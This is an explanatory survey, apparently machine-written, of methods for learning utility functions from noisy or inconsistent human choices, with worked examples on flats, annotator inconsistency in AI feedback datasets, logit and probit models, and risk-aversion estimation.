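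Suppose someone chooses the P-bet over the $-bet but prices the P-bet at $8 and the $-bet at $12. Each bet is as good to them as its price, and $12 is better than $8, so their prices rank the $-bet above the P-bet. Together with their choice, this forms a cycle. Braga (2003) explains in *Preference Reversal* that the phenomenon seems to imply either that preferences run in circles or that they violate procedure invariance, the principle that the way of asking should not change the preference.

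Slovic and others concluded that people often have no ready-made preference to report, and construct one when asked, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. Asking for a price may draw attention to the prizes, while asking for a choice may draw attention to the chance of winning anything. If that is right, the utility function itself differs from one procedure to the next, so the learner isn't measuring a fixed function badly.

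The traditional evidence for this view is that people who choose the P-bet but price the $-bet higher greatly outnumber those who do the reverse. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that random error can also produce this asymmetry, rather than equal numbers of both reversals. Suppose everyone in a group prefers the P-bet, chooses it 90% of the time, and, because pricing is harder, prices it higher only 60% of the time. If the errors are independent, 36% of the group will choose the P-bet and price the $-bet higher (0.9 × 0.4), while 6% will do the opposite (0.1 × 0.6). The first kind of reversal is six times as common, even though everyone prefers the P-bet in both tasks.

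A person with stable preferences and unbiased noise should favour the same gamble more than half the time under both procedures. But experimenters usually see only the share of a group that favours the safer gamble, and people differ in their preferences and in how noisy their choices are. O'Donoghue and colleagues worked out which pairs of shares, one from each procedure, are compatible with stable preferences. Even under their strongest assumptions, half of all possible pairs are compatible.

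They then applied this standard to 323 earlier experiments and 424 newer ones. In roughly 70–80% of them, people looked more cautious when choosing than when pricing, consistent with the literature. Yet only 20% of the earlier experiments and 12% of the newer ones fell outside the compatible range by more than chance could explain.

However, a test is weak if half of all possible results would pass it. The newer experiments recorded choices and valuations from the same people, so O'Donoghue and colleagues could test whether each person's valuation predicted their choice as well as it should. They sorted the data into 84 groupings and, assuming that preferences and noise both follow normal distributions, rejected stable preferences in about 80% of them.

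The deviations had no common direction, with people more cautious when choosing in about half the groupings and more cautious when valuing in the other half. Choices tended to be more cautious when people compared a sure amount with a two-outcome lottery, while valuations tended to be more cautious when the lottery had three outcomes. When both options were two-outcome lotteries, neither procedure was systematically more cautious. O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that the rejections could also mean that the normal distributions were a poor assumption.

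So the classic asymmetry is weaker evidence for constructed preferences than it once seemed, but the linked data suggest that noise alone doesn't explain the mismatch. The direction of the mismatch varies with the type of question, so a learner can't correct for it by raising or lowering every price by the same amount. It is safer to fit choices and prices separately and combine them only if the two utility functions agree.

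### Answers with no preference behind them

Some people answer without having any opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several political issues, people who answered the same question months apart gave nearly unrelated answers. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People may give them to cooperate or to avoid looking ignorant. The distribution of answers can change sharply when a survey adds an "I don't know" option.

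Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the same thing happens when AI developers collect judgements from human annotators for training. They sort the annotators' answers into four types. A non-attitude carries no information about what the annotator values. A constructed preference carries some, but depends on what the question drew attention to. A measurement artefact comes from a faulty or misunderstood task. A genuine preference stays much the same over time and across wordings. They recommend discarding or downweighting non-attitudes, redesigning the questions that produce constructed preferences, fixing the tasks that produce artefacts, and training on genuine preferences.

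Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the four types in PRISM, a data set in which people score the responses of language models. In 44 cases, an annotator had scored the same exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

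One annotator scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because the answer seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The classification relied largely on the content of the exchange, so it is partly a matter of judgement. The different scores for the "Hello" reply might equally come from an annotator who moved the slider without looking.

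Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of wording with PluriHarms, a data set in which 100 annotators rated how harmful requests to an AI system were. Three pairs of requests had the same meaning in different words. An annotator's two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of these cases, and by more than 30 points in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. The 36% rate of inconsistency across the whole data set is harder to interpret, because it includes four pairs in which one request was more harmful than the other.

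The inconsistency also affected the overall verdicts. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of the requests. They see this as evidence that inconsistency biases the verdicts towards leniency instead of cancelling out.

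Part of this result may simply reflect how annotators use the rating scale. An annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves, so they will look both strict and consistent. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close verdicts. The 18.6% figure measures how much the labels depend on whose answers count, not whether the remaining annotators are right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

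Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, so developers can't eliminate them by screening out inattentive people. They also can't simply recruit a more consistent type of person, because the study found that traits such as demographics and ideology explained little or none of the differences in inconsistency.

Repeating a question to the same annotators does not reveal that they interpret it differently from one another. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean supportive, each can answer consistently while judging a different thing. They then appear to disagree about values when they differ in how they read the word. Researchers can detect this by interviewing annotators, or by checking whether different groups respond to the same items in different patterns.

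### How repeat rates limit accuracy

Reversals also limit how well any model can predict a person's choices. Suppose someone picks A over B with probability q, where q is at least ½. The best possible prediction is always A, and it is right with probability q. If the answers are independent, two of them agree when both are A or both are B, so the repeat rate is

r = q² + (1 − q)²

For q = 0.8 this gives 0.68. A person who agrees with themselves 68% of the time is therefore predictable up to 80% of the time. Solving for q gives the ceiling from the repeat rate:

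q = (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

This holds if every question is equally hard. If some questions have firm answers and others are toss-ups, the same average repeat rate gives a lower ceiling, which can be as low as r. For example, if a person always gives the same answer to 36% of questions and tosses a coin for the rest, the repeat rate is again 68%, but no model can predict more than 68% of their choices. So for a given repeat rate r, the ceiling is somewhere between r and q.

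In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two responses to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the comparisons again and preferred the same response 68% of the time. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

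For the "much better" comparisons, the formula gives a ceiling of about 74% to 85%. The reward model in the same study predicted 72.8% of people's choices on comparisons of that kind, so its room for improvement might be anywhere from about 1 to 12 percentage points. The range is rough because it is based on 46 repeated comparisons by ten people, who could also answer "about the same" the second time.

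With more repeats, the learner can directly calculate the most choices a model could match. In the Zurich experiment, where students answered each question four times, a model that makes one fixed prediction per student and pair could match at most 94% of the choices. For the flats in data set 2, a model that makes one prediction per pair can match at most 21 of the 30 choices, and the best ranking matches 19. Reversals account for nine of the misses, and requiring a single ranking adds two more.

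The ceiling can be too high or too low. People who remember their first answer may repeat it out of habit, which makes them look more predictable than they would be on a fresh question. And a model whose inputs include the circumstances of the choice, such as which flat was at the top of the page, can beat a ceiling calculated for models that use only the options.

A learner can estimate preferences accurately even when individual choices are hard to predict. If someone picks flat A over flat B 80% of the time, no model that sees only the two flats can predict more than 80% of those choices. But with a thousand answers, the learner can estimate that 80% rate to within about 2.5 percentage points.

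## Treating choices as constraints and repairing conflicts

The most direct way to learn a utility function is to treat each choice as a constraint and keep the functions that satisfy all the constraints. This requires no theory of why people make errors, but in practice the learner needs a way to repair conflicts between constraints.

### Inequalities from observed decisions

Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit (2001) applied this approach to people who make several decisions in a row in *Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior*. They represent the problem as a decision tree that branches wherever the person acts or a chance event occurs, and ends in a set of outcomes. The learner is given the tree and its probabilities but not the utilities of the outcomes. It uses what the person does instead of asking about preferences, since direct questions can be hard to answer and the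 answers can be prone to error. Zhang and Parkes (2008) share this concern in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*.

The learner starts with the last decisions in the tree and works backwards. At each decision, it writes the expected utility of every option as a sum of the unknown utilities, weighted by their probabilities. It assumes that the option the person took was at least as good as each alternative, which gives one inequality per alternative. It then treats the person as certain to make the same choice again and moves to the decision before it.

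These inequalities are linear, like those from single choices between lotteries, because the learner only multiplies the unknown utilities by known numbers and adds the results. If each utility is a coordinate in space, each inequality cuts the space along a flat plane and rules out everything on one side. The feasible set is what remains after all the cuts. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell used linear inequalities in 2000 to describe the reward functions that explain an agent's behaviour, and Zhang and Parkes class the 2001 method as a Bayesian extension of Ng and Russell's work.

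The constraints can be non-linear when the learner hasn't seen some of the later decisions. Suppose a tenant turns down flat B to join a waiting list, which gives an even chance of flat A and otherwise a later choice between B and C. The tenant gets A, so the learner never sees the later choice. The list was worth ½u(A) + ½max(u(B), u(C)), which is not linear in the utilities because of the maximum.

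Chajewska and colleagues replace the exact value with linear bounds. For the option the person took, the learner gives each unknown utility the largest weight it could have under any later choice, and for the rejected options, the smallest. The waiting list then counts as ½u(A) + ½u(B) + ½u(C). This never excludes the true utility function, but it also keeps some functions that are inconsistent with the person's choices. For example, utilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 for A, B and C satisfy the bounds, because the list counts as 0.55 and flat B as 0.5. But the list's real value under those utilities is 0.4, so the tenant would have kept flat B.

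### Picking one function from the feasible set

The utility functions in the feasible set all fit the observed choices, but they can predict different future choices. If u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, a tenant who accepts flat B over an even chance of A or C could have any u(B) from 0.5 to 1. If the next lottery gives A with probability 0.75 and C otherwise, a tenant with u(B) = 0.6 would take the lottery, while one with u(B) = 0.9 would keep flat B.

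Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that in sequences of decisions, a utility function that fits a person's choices can give wrong predictions once the probabilities or the rewards change, even when the learner knows exactly how the person behaves in the original setting. Observing the same person in several settings helps because each setting rules out different utility functions.

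Chajewska and colleagues choose among the remaining functions with a prior, a probability distribution over utility functions that the learner holds before seeing any choices. The learner sets the probability of every function outside the feasible set to zero and rescales the rest. It usually can't calculate the result exactly, so it draws a sample by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits functions in proportion to their probability. If every u(B) between 0 and 1 was equally likely initially, every value between 0.5 and 1 is equally likely after the tenant accepts flat B, and the average is 0.75. If earlier tenants mostly had values around 0.4, the prior would favour values just above 0.5 among those that remain.

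A learner without a prior can pick a point near the middle of the feasible set. In *Learning Utility Functions by Imputing*, Hansen, Lok and Poulsen (2005) describe a method called FLUF that uses the same inequalities as Chajewska and colleagues but picks the centre of the largest sphere that fits inside the feasible set. They argue that the relaxed bounds let in functions that don't belong, and that these probably lie near the edges.

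Let v₁ to vₘ be the unknown utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, and write each inequality as c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₘvₘ ≥ 0. The distance from a point to the edge of that inequality is the left-hand side divided by √(c₁² + c₂² + … + cₘ²). The sphere fits if its centre is at least one radius r from every edge, so the learner solves this linear programme:

maximise r, subject to

c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₘvₘ ≥ r√(c₁² + c₂² + … + cₘ²) for every inequality

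r ≤ vᵢ ≤ 1 − r for every utility

The sphere also keeps the learner away from the trivial utility function. If every outcome has the same utility, both sides of each original inequality are equal, so the trivial function lies exactly on the edge, where no sphere with a positive radius can have its centre. (This applies when the learner has seen all the decisions and doesn't need the relaxed bounds.)

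### A worked example with three flats

Suppose the tenant picks A over B, picks B over C, and accepts B over an even chance of A or C. The linear programme then has three inequalities from the choices:

| Choice | Inequality |
|---|---|
| A over B | u(A) − u(B) ≥ 1.41r |
| B over C | u(B) − u(C) ≥ 1.41r |
| B over an even chance of A or C | u(B) − ½u(A) − ½u(C) ≥ 1.22r |

The third inequality requires the gap between B and C to exceed the gap between A and B by at least 2.45r. The smallest gaps that satisfy all three inequalities are 1.41r between A and B and 3.86r between B and C. There must also be a distance of at least r below C and r above A for the sphere to fit. These lengths add up to 7.28r and must fit between 0 and 1, so the largest possible r is about 0.137. The utilities are then 0.14 for C, 0.67 for B and 0.86 for A.

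If the learner rescales these so that u(C) = 0 and u(A) = 1, flat B gets 0.73. But if it had fixed those two values from the start, only u(B) would have been unknown, and the centre of its range, from 0.5 to 1, is 0.75. The answer therefore depends slightly on how the learner sets up the scale, even though the scale is only a convention. Other definitions of the centre are possible, and *Learning in Inverse Optimization* (Scroccaro, Atasoy and Esfahani, 2025) uses one called the incenter.

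Suppose the tenant also picks C over A, perhaps after misreading a listing. This adds the constraint u(C) − u(A) ≥ 1.41r. The first two inequalities together require u(A) − u(C) ≥ 2.83r, so r must be zero and the three utilities must be equal. If the inequalities are strict, the feasible set is empty.

### Allowing violations at a penalty

The crudest repair is to delete inequalities, such as the oldest or the newest, until the rest are consistent. But this ignores the deleted choices and treats the others as certain.

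Nielsen and Jensen treat contradictions as random deviations, and take each choice as evidence about the true utility function rather than as a guarantee that the corresponding inequality holds. They work with influence diagrams, which are usually more compact than decision trees. Their first algorithm learns in batch, and their second adapts as observations arrive, which suits people whose preferences change. They report that both approach the true utility function even with very few observations, though one can check this only for a decision-maker whose utilities are already known.

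A more general repair keeps every inequality but lets the utility function violate it at a price. The learner adds a slack variable s to each choice, which measures the size of the violation, and minimises the total slack. If the person picked i over j, the constraint becomes

u(i) − u(j) ≥ m − s, with s ≥ 0

The margin m is a small positive number that the learner chooses. Without it, the trivial function would satisfy every constraint with no slack. The problem is still a linear programme and always has a solution, because enough slack can satisfy any constraint. If some choices seem more reliable than others, the learner can penalise violations of their constraints more heavily. Support vector machines, a standard tool for classification in machine learning, use the same kind of penalty.

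For data set 1, in which the tenant compared each pair of flats ten times, let m = 0.1. The trivial function needs a slack of 0.1 for each of the 30 choices, or 3.0 in total. The best solution puts A 0.1 above B and B 0.1 above C. Each of the two choices of B over A and the three of C over B needs a slack of 0.2, and the one choice of C over A needs 0.3, for a total of 1.3. The learner therefore recovers the ranking A, B, C, whereas treating every choice as binding left only the trivial function.

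The sizes of the gaps mean much less. Both are 0.1 because the margin is 0.1, and they would be the same whether the tenant had picked A over B six times out of ten or all ten. The method uses the counts only to decide which choices to violate.

In data set 2, where the majority choices form a cycle, the best solution gives B and C the same utility and puts A 0.1 above them, for a total slack of 2.6. B and C tie even though the tenant picked B over C seven times out of ten, because lowering C would increase the violation for each of the six choices of C over A. With all the gaps at 0.1, as in data set 1, the total slack would be 2.8.

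### Limiting the number of errors

The learner can also count violations and ignore their size. A slip of attention is just as likely to reverse a large preference as a small one, so a large violation isn't necessarily worse. Dimitris Bertsimas and Allison O'Hair took this approach in *Learning Preferences Under Noise and Loss Aversion* (2013). They give each answer a yes-or-no variable that reverses its inequality when the answer is wrong, and they limit how many answers can be wrong. The feasible set then contains every utility function that fits the answers after some permitted set of reversals.

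The result depends heavily on the limit. In data set 1, the ranking A, B, C requires six reversals, so a lower limit leaves no strict ranking. A limit of six leaves only that ranking, and a limit of ten also allows A, C, B. In data set 2, the learner must allow 11 reversals to get any ranking. If it allows 13, it also gets C, A, B, so it can no longer tell whether A or C is the best flat. The learner can't determine the right limit from the choices alone, although repeated questions give some idea of how often the person makes errors.

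Finding the fewest reversals is also computationally harder than solving a linear programme with slack variables, because it is the same problem as computing the Houtman–Maks index. The linear programme can handle far more data.

### Decisions that hold up in the worst case

The learner can make a recommendation without settling on one utility function by looking for the option that does best under the least favourable function in the feasible set. Chen and Liu call this approach preference robust optimisation.

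For example, suppose u(A) = 1, u(C) = 0, and the learner has narrowed u(B) only to between 0.5 and 1. It must recommend flat B or a lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C. The lottery has an expected utility of 0.6 whatever u(B) is, while flat B might be worth only 0.5, so a worst-case learner recommends the lottery. A learner that uses the centre of the sphere estimates u(B) at 0.73, so it recommends flat B.

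The worst case may be very unlikely, so Bertsimas and O'Hair also use a milder criterion, conditional value at risk, which is the average over a chosen share of the worst cases. They use it to allow for loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Suppose all values of u(B) from 0.5 to 1 are equally likely. The average of u(B) over the worst half of cases is 0.625, so flat B beats the lottery. Over the worst fifth, the average is 0.55, so the lottery beats flat B. The learner can adjust this share to match how strongly the person dislikes bad surprises.

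General knowledge about preferences can shrink the feasible set without observing more choices. Chen and Liu list three common assumptions about money: more is better, the utility function is concave, and utility never rises faster than some fixed rate. If u(€0) = 0 and u(€100) = 1, concavity alone implies that u(€50) is at least 0.5. The learner can add all three assumptions as linear constraints.

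These methods are fast. For ten flats, the linear programme for the largest sphere has only 11 unknowns, even though the flats can be ranked in millions of ways. The learner also doesn't need a formula for how utilities turn into choices. If all the inequalities are true, the worst-case guarantee holds whatever shape the utility function has.

### When one error excludes the truth

The worst-case guarantee depends on every answer being right, and Chen and Liu criticise research on robust optimisation for paying limited attention to random errors. A single wrong answer excludes the true utility function from the feasible set, because it gives an inequality that the function violates. If each answer is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, 30 answers will all be right only about 21% of the time. The other 79% of the time, the guarantee covers a set of functions that doesn't include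 the true one.

Slack variables and limits on reversals only partly solve the problem, because neither includes a probability of error. For instance, a learner that minimises total slack cannot calculate whether three violations in 30 choices are to be expected or are a sign that the tenant's tastes have changed.

An early error can go unnoticed when the learner uses the feasible set to choose its next question. Suppose the tenant's true u(B) is 0.4, but on the first question they mistakenly choose flat B over an even chance of A or C. The learner raises its lower limit for u(B) to 0.5 and tests the middle of the remaining range, with a lottery that gives A with probability 0.75. The tenant correctly takes the lottery, so the learner lowers its upper limit to 0.75. It then tests 0.625 and keeps halving the range in this way.

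After ten correct answers, the learner has narrowed u(B) to between 0.5 and 0.5005. This estimate looks extremely precise, and no contradiction has appeared because none of the questions used a probability below 0.5. Repeating the first question would probably have exposed the mistake.

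## Modelling random error in choices

Unlike slack variables and limits on reversals, a choice model includes a probability of error. Given a utility function, it assigns a probability to each choice the person could make, so the learner can compare utility functions by how probable they make all the recorded choices. A mistaken choice is then evidence against the true utility function but does not rule it out.

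### Normal noise and the logit rule

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that people's impressions of the same thing vary from moment to moment. In his model, the tenant's impression of a flat is its utility plus a random disturbance from a normal distribution, and the tenant picks the flat with the better impression. If the disturbances are independent and each has standard deviation s, their difference has standard deviation s√2, so

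P(A over B) = Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / (s√2))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Flats of equal utility split evenly, and a gap of s√2 leads the tenant to pick the better flat 84% of the time. Statisticians call this the probit model.

The logit rule comes from the same reasoning with a different disturbance, the Gumbel distribution, which has slightly heavier tails than the normal. A Gumbel disturbance with scale σ falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x/σ)). Chen and Liu derive the rule by holding one disturbance fixed and then averaging over it. Let d be the gap u(A) − u(B), and suppose the disturbance to A is x. The tenant picks A if the disturbance to B is below x + d, which has probability exp(−exp(−(x + d)/σ)). To average over x, substitute t = exp(−x/σ), which gives

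∫ exp(−t) · exp(−t·exp(−d/σ)) dt = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/σ)), with t running from 0 to infinity

Writing the precision as β = 1/σ and multiplying top and bottom by exp(βu(A)) gives the logit rule:

P(A over B) = exp(βu(A)) / (exp(βu(A)) + exp(βu(B)))

At β = 0 the tenant picks at random. As β grows, the probability of picking the better flat approaches 1.

The logit and probit models make nearly the same predictions for choices between two options, but they can differ more when there are three or more. Under the logit rule, the odds of choosing one flat over another stay the same whatever else is available. Suppose a tenant likes flats A and B equally, and a second flat identical to A comes on the market. The logit rule gives each of the three flats a third of the choices, so B's share falls from a half to a third. A tenant who sees the identical flats as one option would still pick B half the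 time. As Benavoli and Azzimonti explain, the standard logit model for several options treats the random errors as independent, while the probit version lets them be correlated, so the tenant's valuations of similar flats can rise and fall together.

The logit rule depends on precision β and utility only through their product. A utility gap of 1.4 with a precision of 1 gives the same probabilities as a gap of 0.7 with a precision of 2, so the learner can't tell from choices alone whether a person is careless with strong preferences or careful with weak ones. The learner has to choose the scale of utility by convention. It can set β = 1, which measures utility in units of noise, or fix the utilities of two options and estimate β.

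### Fitting the two data sets

Maximum likelihood estimation picks the utilities that make the recorded choices most probable. Under the logit rule, the learner maximises the sum over all choices of

−ln(1 + exp(−β × (utility of the flat picked − utility of the flat passed over)))

This sum has no false peaks, so a computer can climb to the top from any starting point.

With β = 1, the 8–2 split between A and B in data set 1, or odds of 4 to 1, implies a utility gap of ln 4, or 1.39, under the logit rule. The 7–3 split between B and C gives a gap of ln(7/3), or 0.85. The gap between A and C must be the sum of these, 2.23, which predicts that the tenant picks A over C 90.3% of the time. The tenant did so nine times out of ten. Fitting all three pairs together changes the first two gaps only slightly, to 1.38 and 0.84.

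These utilities make the 30 choices about 620 times as probable as the trivial utility function does. If the learner sets u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, the same fit gives u(B) = 0.38 and a precision of 2.2. The learner has therefore estimated the relative sizes of the gaps from the reversals, without any lotteries. Assuming normal noise also gives a u(B) of about 0.38. But with only 30 choices, the standard errors of the gaps are about 0.67 and 0.61, so the learner can't be confident that the gap between A and B is the larger one.

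In data set 2, A wins 12 comparisons and B and C win 9 each. When every pair of flats is compared equally often, the logit rule gives equal utilities to flats with equal numbers of wins. B and C therefore have the same utility, and A's is 0.41 higher.

| Pair | Observed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 60% |
| B over C | 70% | 50% |
| A over C | 40% | 60% |

The learner can measure how bad this fit is by calculating the deviance, which is twice the difference between the log-likelihood when each pair has its own observed rate and the log-likelihood under the model. Data set 2 has a deviance of 5.1. The model fits three observed rates with two gaps, which leaves one degree of freedom. If the logit rule were correct, a deviance this large would occur about 2.4% of the time, although that figure is approximate because each pair has only ten comparisons. For data set 1, the deviance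 is below 0.01.

Changing the shape of the noise doesn't improve the fit, since the probit model also has a deviance of 5.1. Both models require A over C to be the tenant's most reliable choice, so noise of this kind around a fixed utility function explains data set 2 poorly.

### Slips, hard questions and changing tastes

In the simplest alternative, the tenant picks the worse flat with the same probability τ on every question, however much worse it is. Economists call this kind of slip a tremble. The best-fitting ranking is then the one with the fewest reversals, which is the same one that the Houtman–Maks index finds. The estimated value of τ is 20% for data set 1 and 37% for data set 2. Because τ is the same for every pair, the fit ranks the flats but does not measure the differences in utility between them.

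A fixed slip rate fits data set 2 somewhat better than the logit rule, with a deviance of 3.7, because it doesn't require A over C to be the most reliable choice. But the tenant would have to slip on 11 of 30 questions. The model also conflicts with the Zurich experiment, where students reversed far more choices on hard pairs than on easy ones. A small slip rate is more plausible as an addition to the logit rule, to account for lapses of attention when one option is plainly better.

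The size of the error can also depend on the question. Chen and Liu cite a model by David Buschena and David Zilberman (2000) in which the standard deviation of the noise varies between decision problems. Two flats in the same street are easy to compare even if they differ little in utility, while a cheap flat far from work and an expensive one nearby are hard to compare. If the utilities differ by 1, the tenant picks the better flat 73% of the time when σ = 1, but only 62% when σ = 2. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe a related model in which the person can't tell two options apart if their utilities are too close.

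If the comparison between A and C is given its own error size, the deviance of data set 2 falls to 0.4. The model then treats that comparison as so hard that the tenant answers at random. But it fits three observed rates with three free parameters, so the good fit is not evidence for it. To test the idea, the learner would have to tie the error size to something observable, such as the number of ways in which the flats differ, and check the prediction on other pairs.

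In the last kind of model, the tenant makes no errors. Before each choice they draw a new utility function, perhaps because they care more about the commute on some days than on others, and they maximise it exactly. Any ranking can satisfy at most two of the three statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so the probabilities of the three statements can't add up to more than 2. In data set 2 they add up to 2.1, which is close enough to 2 that chance could explain the difference. A tenant who holds the ranking A, B, C 44% of the time, C, A, B 33% of the time and B, C, A 23% of the time would fit the data well.

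| Model | What varies between choices | Free numbers | Deviance, data set 1 | Deviance, data set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probit | Impression of each flat, normal noise | 2 | 0.01 | 5.1 |
| Logit | Impression of each flat, Gumbel noise | 2 | Below 0.01 | 5.1 |
| Fixed slip | Whether the tenant slips | 1, plus a ranking | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Logit, separate error for A and C | Impression of each flat, noisier for one pair | 3 | 0 | 0.4 |
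| Redrawn ranking | The ranking itself | 5 | 0 | 0.2 |

The last two models fit well largely because they are so flexible. When the rankings are redrawn, the learner also has no single utility function to recover. A group of tenants with fixed but different rankings would produce the same numbers.

### When noise makes cautious people look bold

Economists often use the logit rule to measure attitudes to risk. They choose a family of utility functions in which one number stands for risk aversion, and find the value that best fits a person's choices between gambles. Apesteguia and Ballester (2018), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, object that beyond a certain level of risk aversion, the model predicts that a more risk-averse person is more likely to choose the riskier gamble.

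Their example, from the 2015 version of *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, is a choice between $5 for certain and a gamble that pays $1 with probability 0.9 and $60 with probability 0.1. The utility of m dollars is m^(1−ω)/(1−ω), where ω measures risk aversion. People with ω below 0.19 prefer the gamble and everyone else prefers the $5. With a precision of 1, the logit rule gives these probabilities:

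| Risk aversion ω | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of gambling | 87% | 25% | 22% | 33% | 44% |

The reversal happens because the unit of utility is arbitrary. In this family of functions, the utilities of different amounts move closer together as ω rises. The utilities of $1 and $5 differ by 4 when ω = 0 but by only 0.25 when ω = 5. The noise stays the same size, so it outweighs the preferences of very cautious people.

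Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the problem arises for the two most common families of utility functions, for any independent noise with the same distribution for each option, and for every pair of gambles in which cautious people prefer one and bold people the other. As a result, two very different levels of risk aversion can fit the same choices. The estimates also have an upper limit. If the learner has data on only the pair that includes the $5 and keeps the precision at 1, it estimates a risk aversion of 0.75 for anyone who always takes the $5, however cautious they are.

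Their remedy is to put the noise into ω instead of into the utilities. At each choice, the person adds a random disturbance to their usual risk aversion and maximises the resulting utility function. They gamble whenever the disturbed value is below 0.19. If the disturbance has a logistic distribution with precision λ, then

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + exp(λ(ω − 0.19)))

If the risk-aversion parameter is redrawn for each choice from a distribution centred on ω, the probability of choosing the riskier gamble always falls as ω rises. With λ = 1, it falls from 36% at ω = 0.75 to under 1% at ω = 5. Apesteguia and Ballester applied both this model and the logit rule to data from an earlier experiment with 253 people. Estimated average risk aversion was 0.66 under the logit rule and 0.75 with the redrawn parameter. The difference was larger for the most risk-averse participants, whose estimates were 1.46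 and 1.87 respectively.

Under this remedy, a person who only redraws ω would never choose a 10% chance of a prize over a 20% chance of the same prize, because every function in the family ranks the 20% chance higher. Some of Adamo and Coricelli's participants did make choices of this kind. The model gives any such choice probability zero, so the learner has to add a small slip rate before it can fit real data.

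Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, argue that Apesteguia and Ballester require too much. If the best outcomes of any gamble are made slightly riskier, while its worst outcome and average stay the same, moderately cautious people will dislike the change. Extremely cautious people will hardly care, because they look almost entirely at the worst outcome. It is then reasonable for them to choose almost at random between the two gambles. The problem is that this choice is a poor test of risk aversion.

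Keffert and Schweizer still reject the usual practice of adding noise to expected utility, and propose adding it to amounts of money instead. When a person chooses between a gamble and a sure amount, they add the noise to the amount the person would accept in place of the gamble. As ω rises, that amount falls towards $1 for the gamble above, so the difference between it and the $5 grows towards $4 instead of shrinking to zero.

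Apesteguia and Ballester's objection is most serious for studies that impose one error size on everyone instead of estimating it for each person. Using the same experimental data, Keffert and Schweizer found that a single error size squeezed the estimates of risk aversion into a narrow range. When each person had their own error size, the estimates mostly agreed with those from other models. Conte and Hey (2026), in *REDRUM*, reach a similar conclusion from simulations. If the learner estimates precision together with risk aversion, the precision adjusts to changes in the scale of utility. Distortions can remain when some groups of questions have a different effective scale from others, but allowing a few different error sizes restores stable estimates.

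### Estimating a utility function of any shape

A formula with one number for risk aversion may not describe a person's utility function well. Chen and Liu instead allow the utility function to be any increasing, concave function with a limited slope. They use choices between lotteries to estimate the function and the size of the error together.

The method estimates utilities only at the amounts of money that appear in the lotteries, because the likelihood depends on no other values of the utility function. It joins these points with straight lines, which does not worsen the fit. It then divides every utility by σ, the size of the error, which turns the problem into a convex programme that standard software solves reliably. The utility of the largest amount is 1 by convention, so it becomes 1/σ after the division, and the learner can recover both σ and the original utilities from the solution.

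If some permitted utility function agrees with every choice, the likelihood keeps rising as the precision grows, so Chen and Liu cap the precision. If no permitted function gives the chosen lotteries a higher total expected utility than the rejected ones, the best precision is zero and the method treats the choices as pure noise. This condition compares only totals, so the method can still produce a usable estimate when a person makes many individual errors.

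Chen and Liu prove that the estimates approach the true utilities under two conditions. First, the questions must be varied enough to determine the utility of each amount of money separately. Each question compares the probabilities that two lotteries give to each amount, so asking the same few questions thousands of times would measure a few combinations of utilities precisely and leave the rest unknown. Second, the number of questions K must grow faster than the number of amounts N, because the estimation error shrinks roughly in proportion to √(N/K). Chen and Liu suggest working in rounds, each with enough varied questions to cover the current amounts, plus one question that introduces a new amount.

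They tested the method on a simulated decision-maker and averaged the results over 30 runs. With 50 amounts, the error fell steadily as the number of questions rose to 5,000. When they instead fixed σ at a tenth or ten times its true value, extra questions hardly helped. Requiring the function to be increasing and concave made the estimates converge faster. With 200 amounts and 1,000 questions, the total error was 1.62 when the questions were varied enough and 2.57 when they were not. Even with only 600 answers, the varied questions gave a lower error than the others did with 1,000.

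However, the simulated person's choices were almost random. Utilities ran from 0 to 1 and σ was 10, so this person would pick $100,000 over nothing only 52.5% of the time. Chen and Liu measured errors on the scale of utility divided by σ, where the true values ran from 0 to 0.1. A learner that gave every amount a utility of zero would have had a total error of about 1.2, less than the 1.62 from 1,000 varied questions. The simulations support the theory about which designs work better, but they give little indication of how many questions a real person would have to answer.

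### Precision for each kind of feedback

The right precision β can differ between kinds of feedback from the same person. Someone teaching a robot may find it easy to say which of two routes is better but hard to steer the robot along a good route. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues point out in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) that earlier work usually set β to 1 or another constant for every kind of feedback.

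The researchers estimate the precision, β, with calibration questions. They tell the person which reward function to pursue, then ask for demonstrations, comparisons or decisions about when to stop the robot. Because the learner knows the reward function, precision is the only unknown. In simulations where a robot moved around a grid of coloured squares, 20 calibration answers were enough for the robot to learn rewards about as well as if it had known the true precision. When the simulated person's choices were very noisy, assuming β = 1 led to much worse results.

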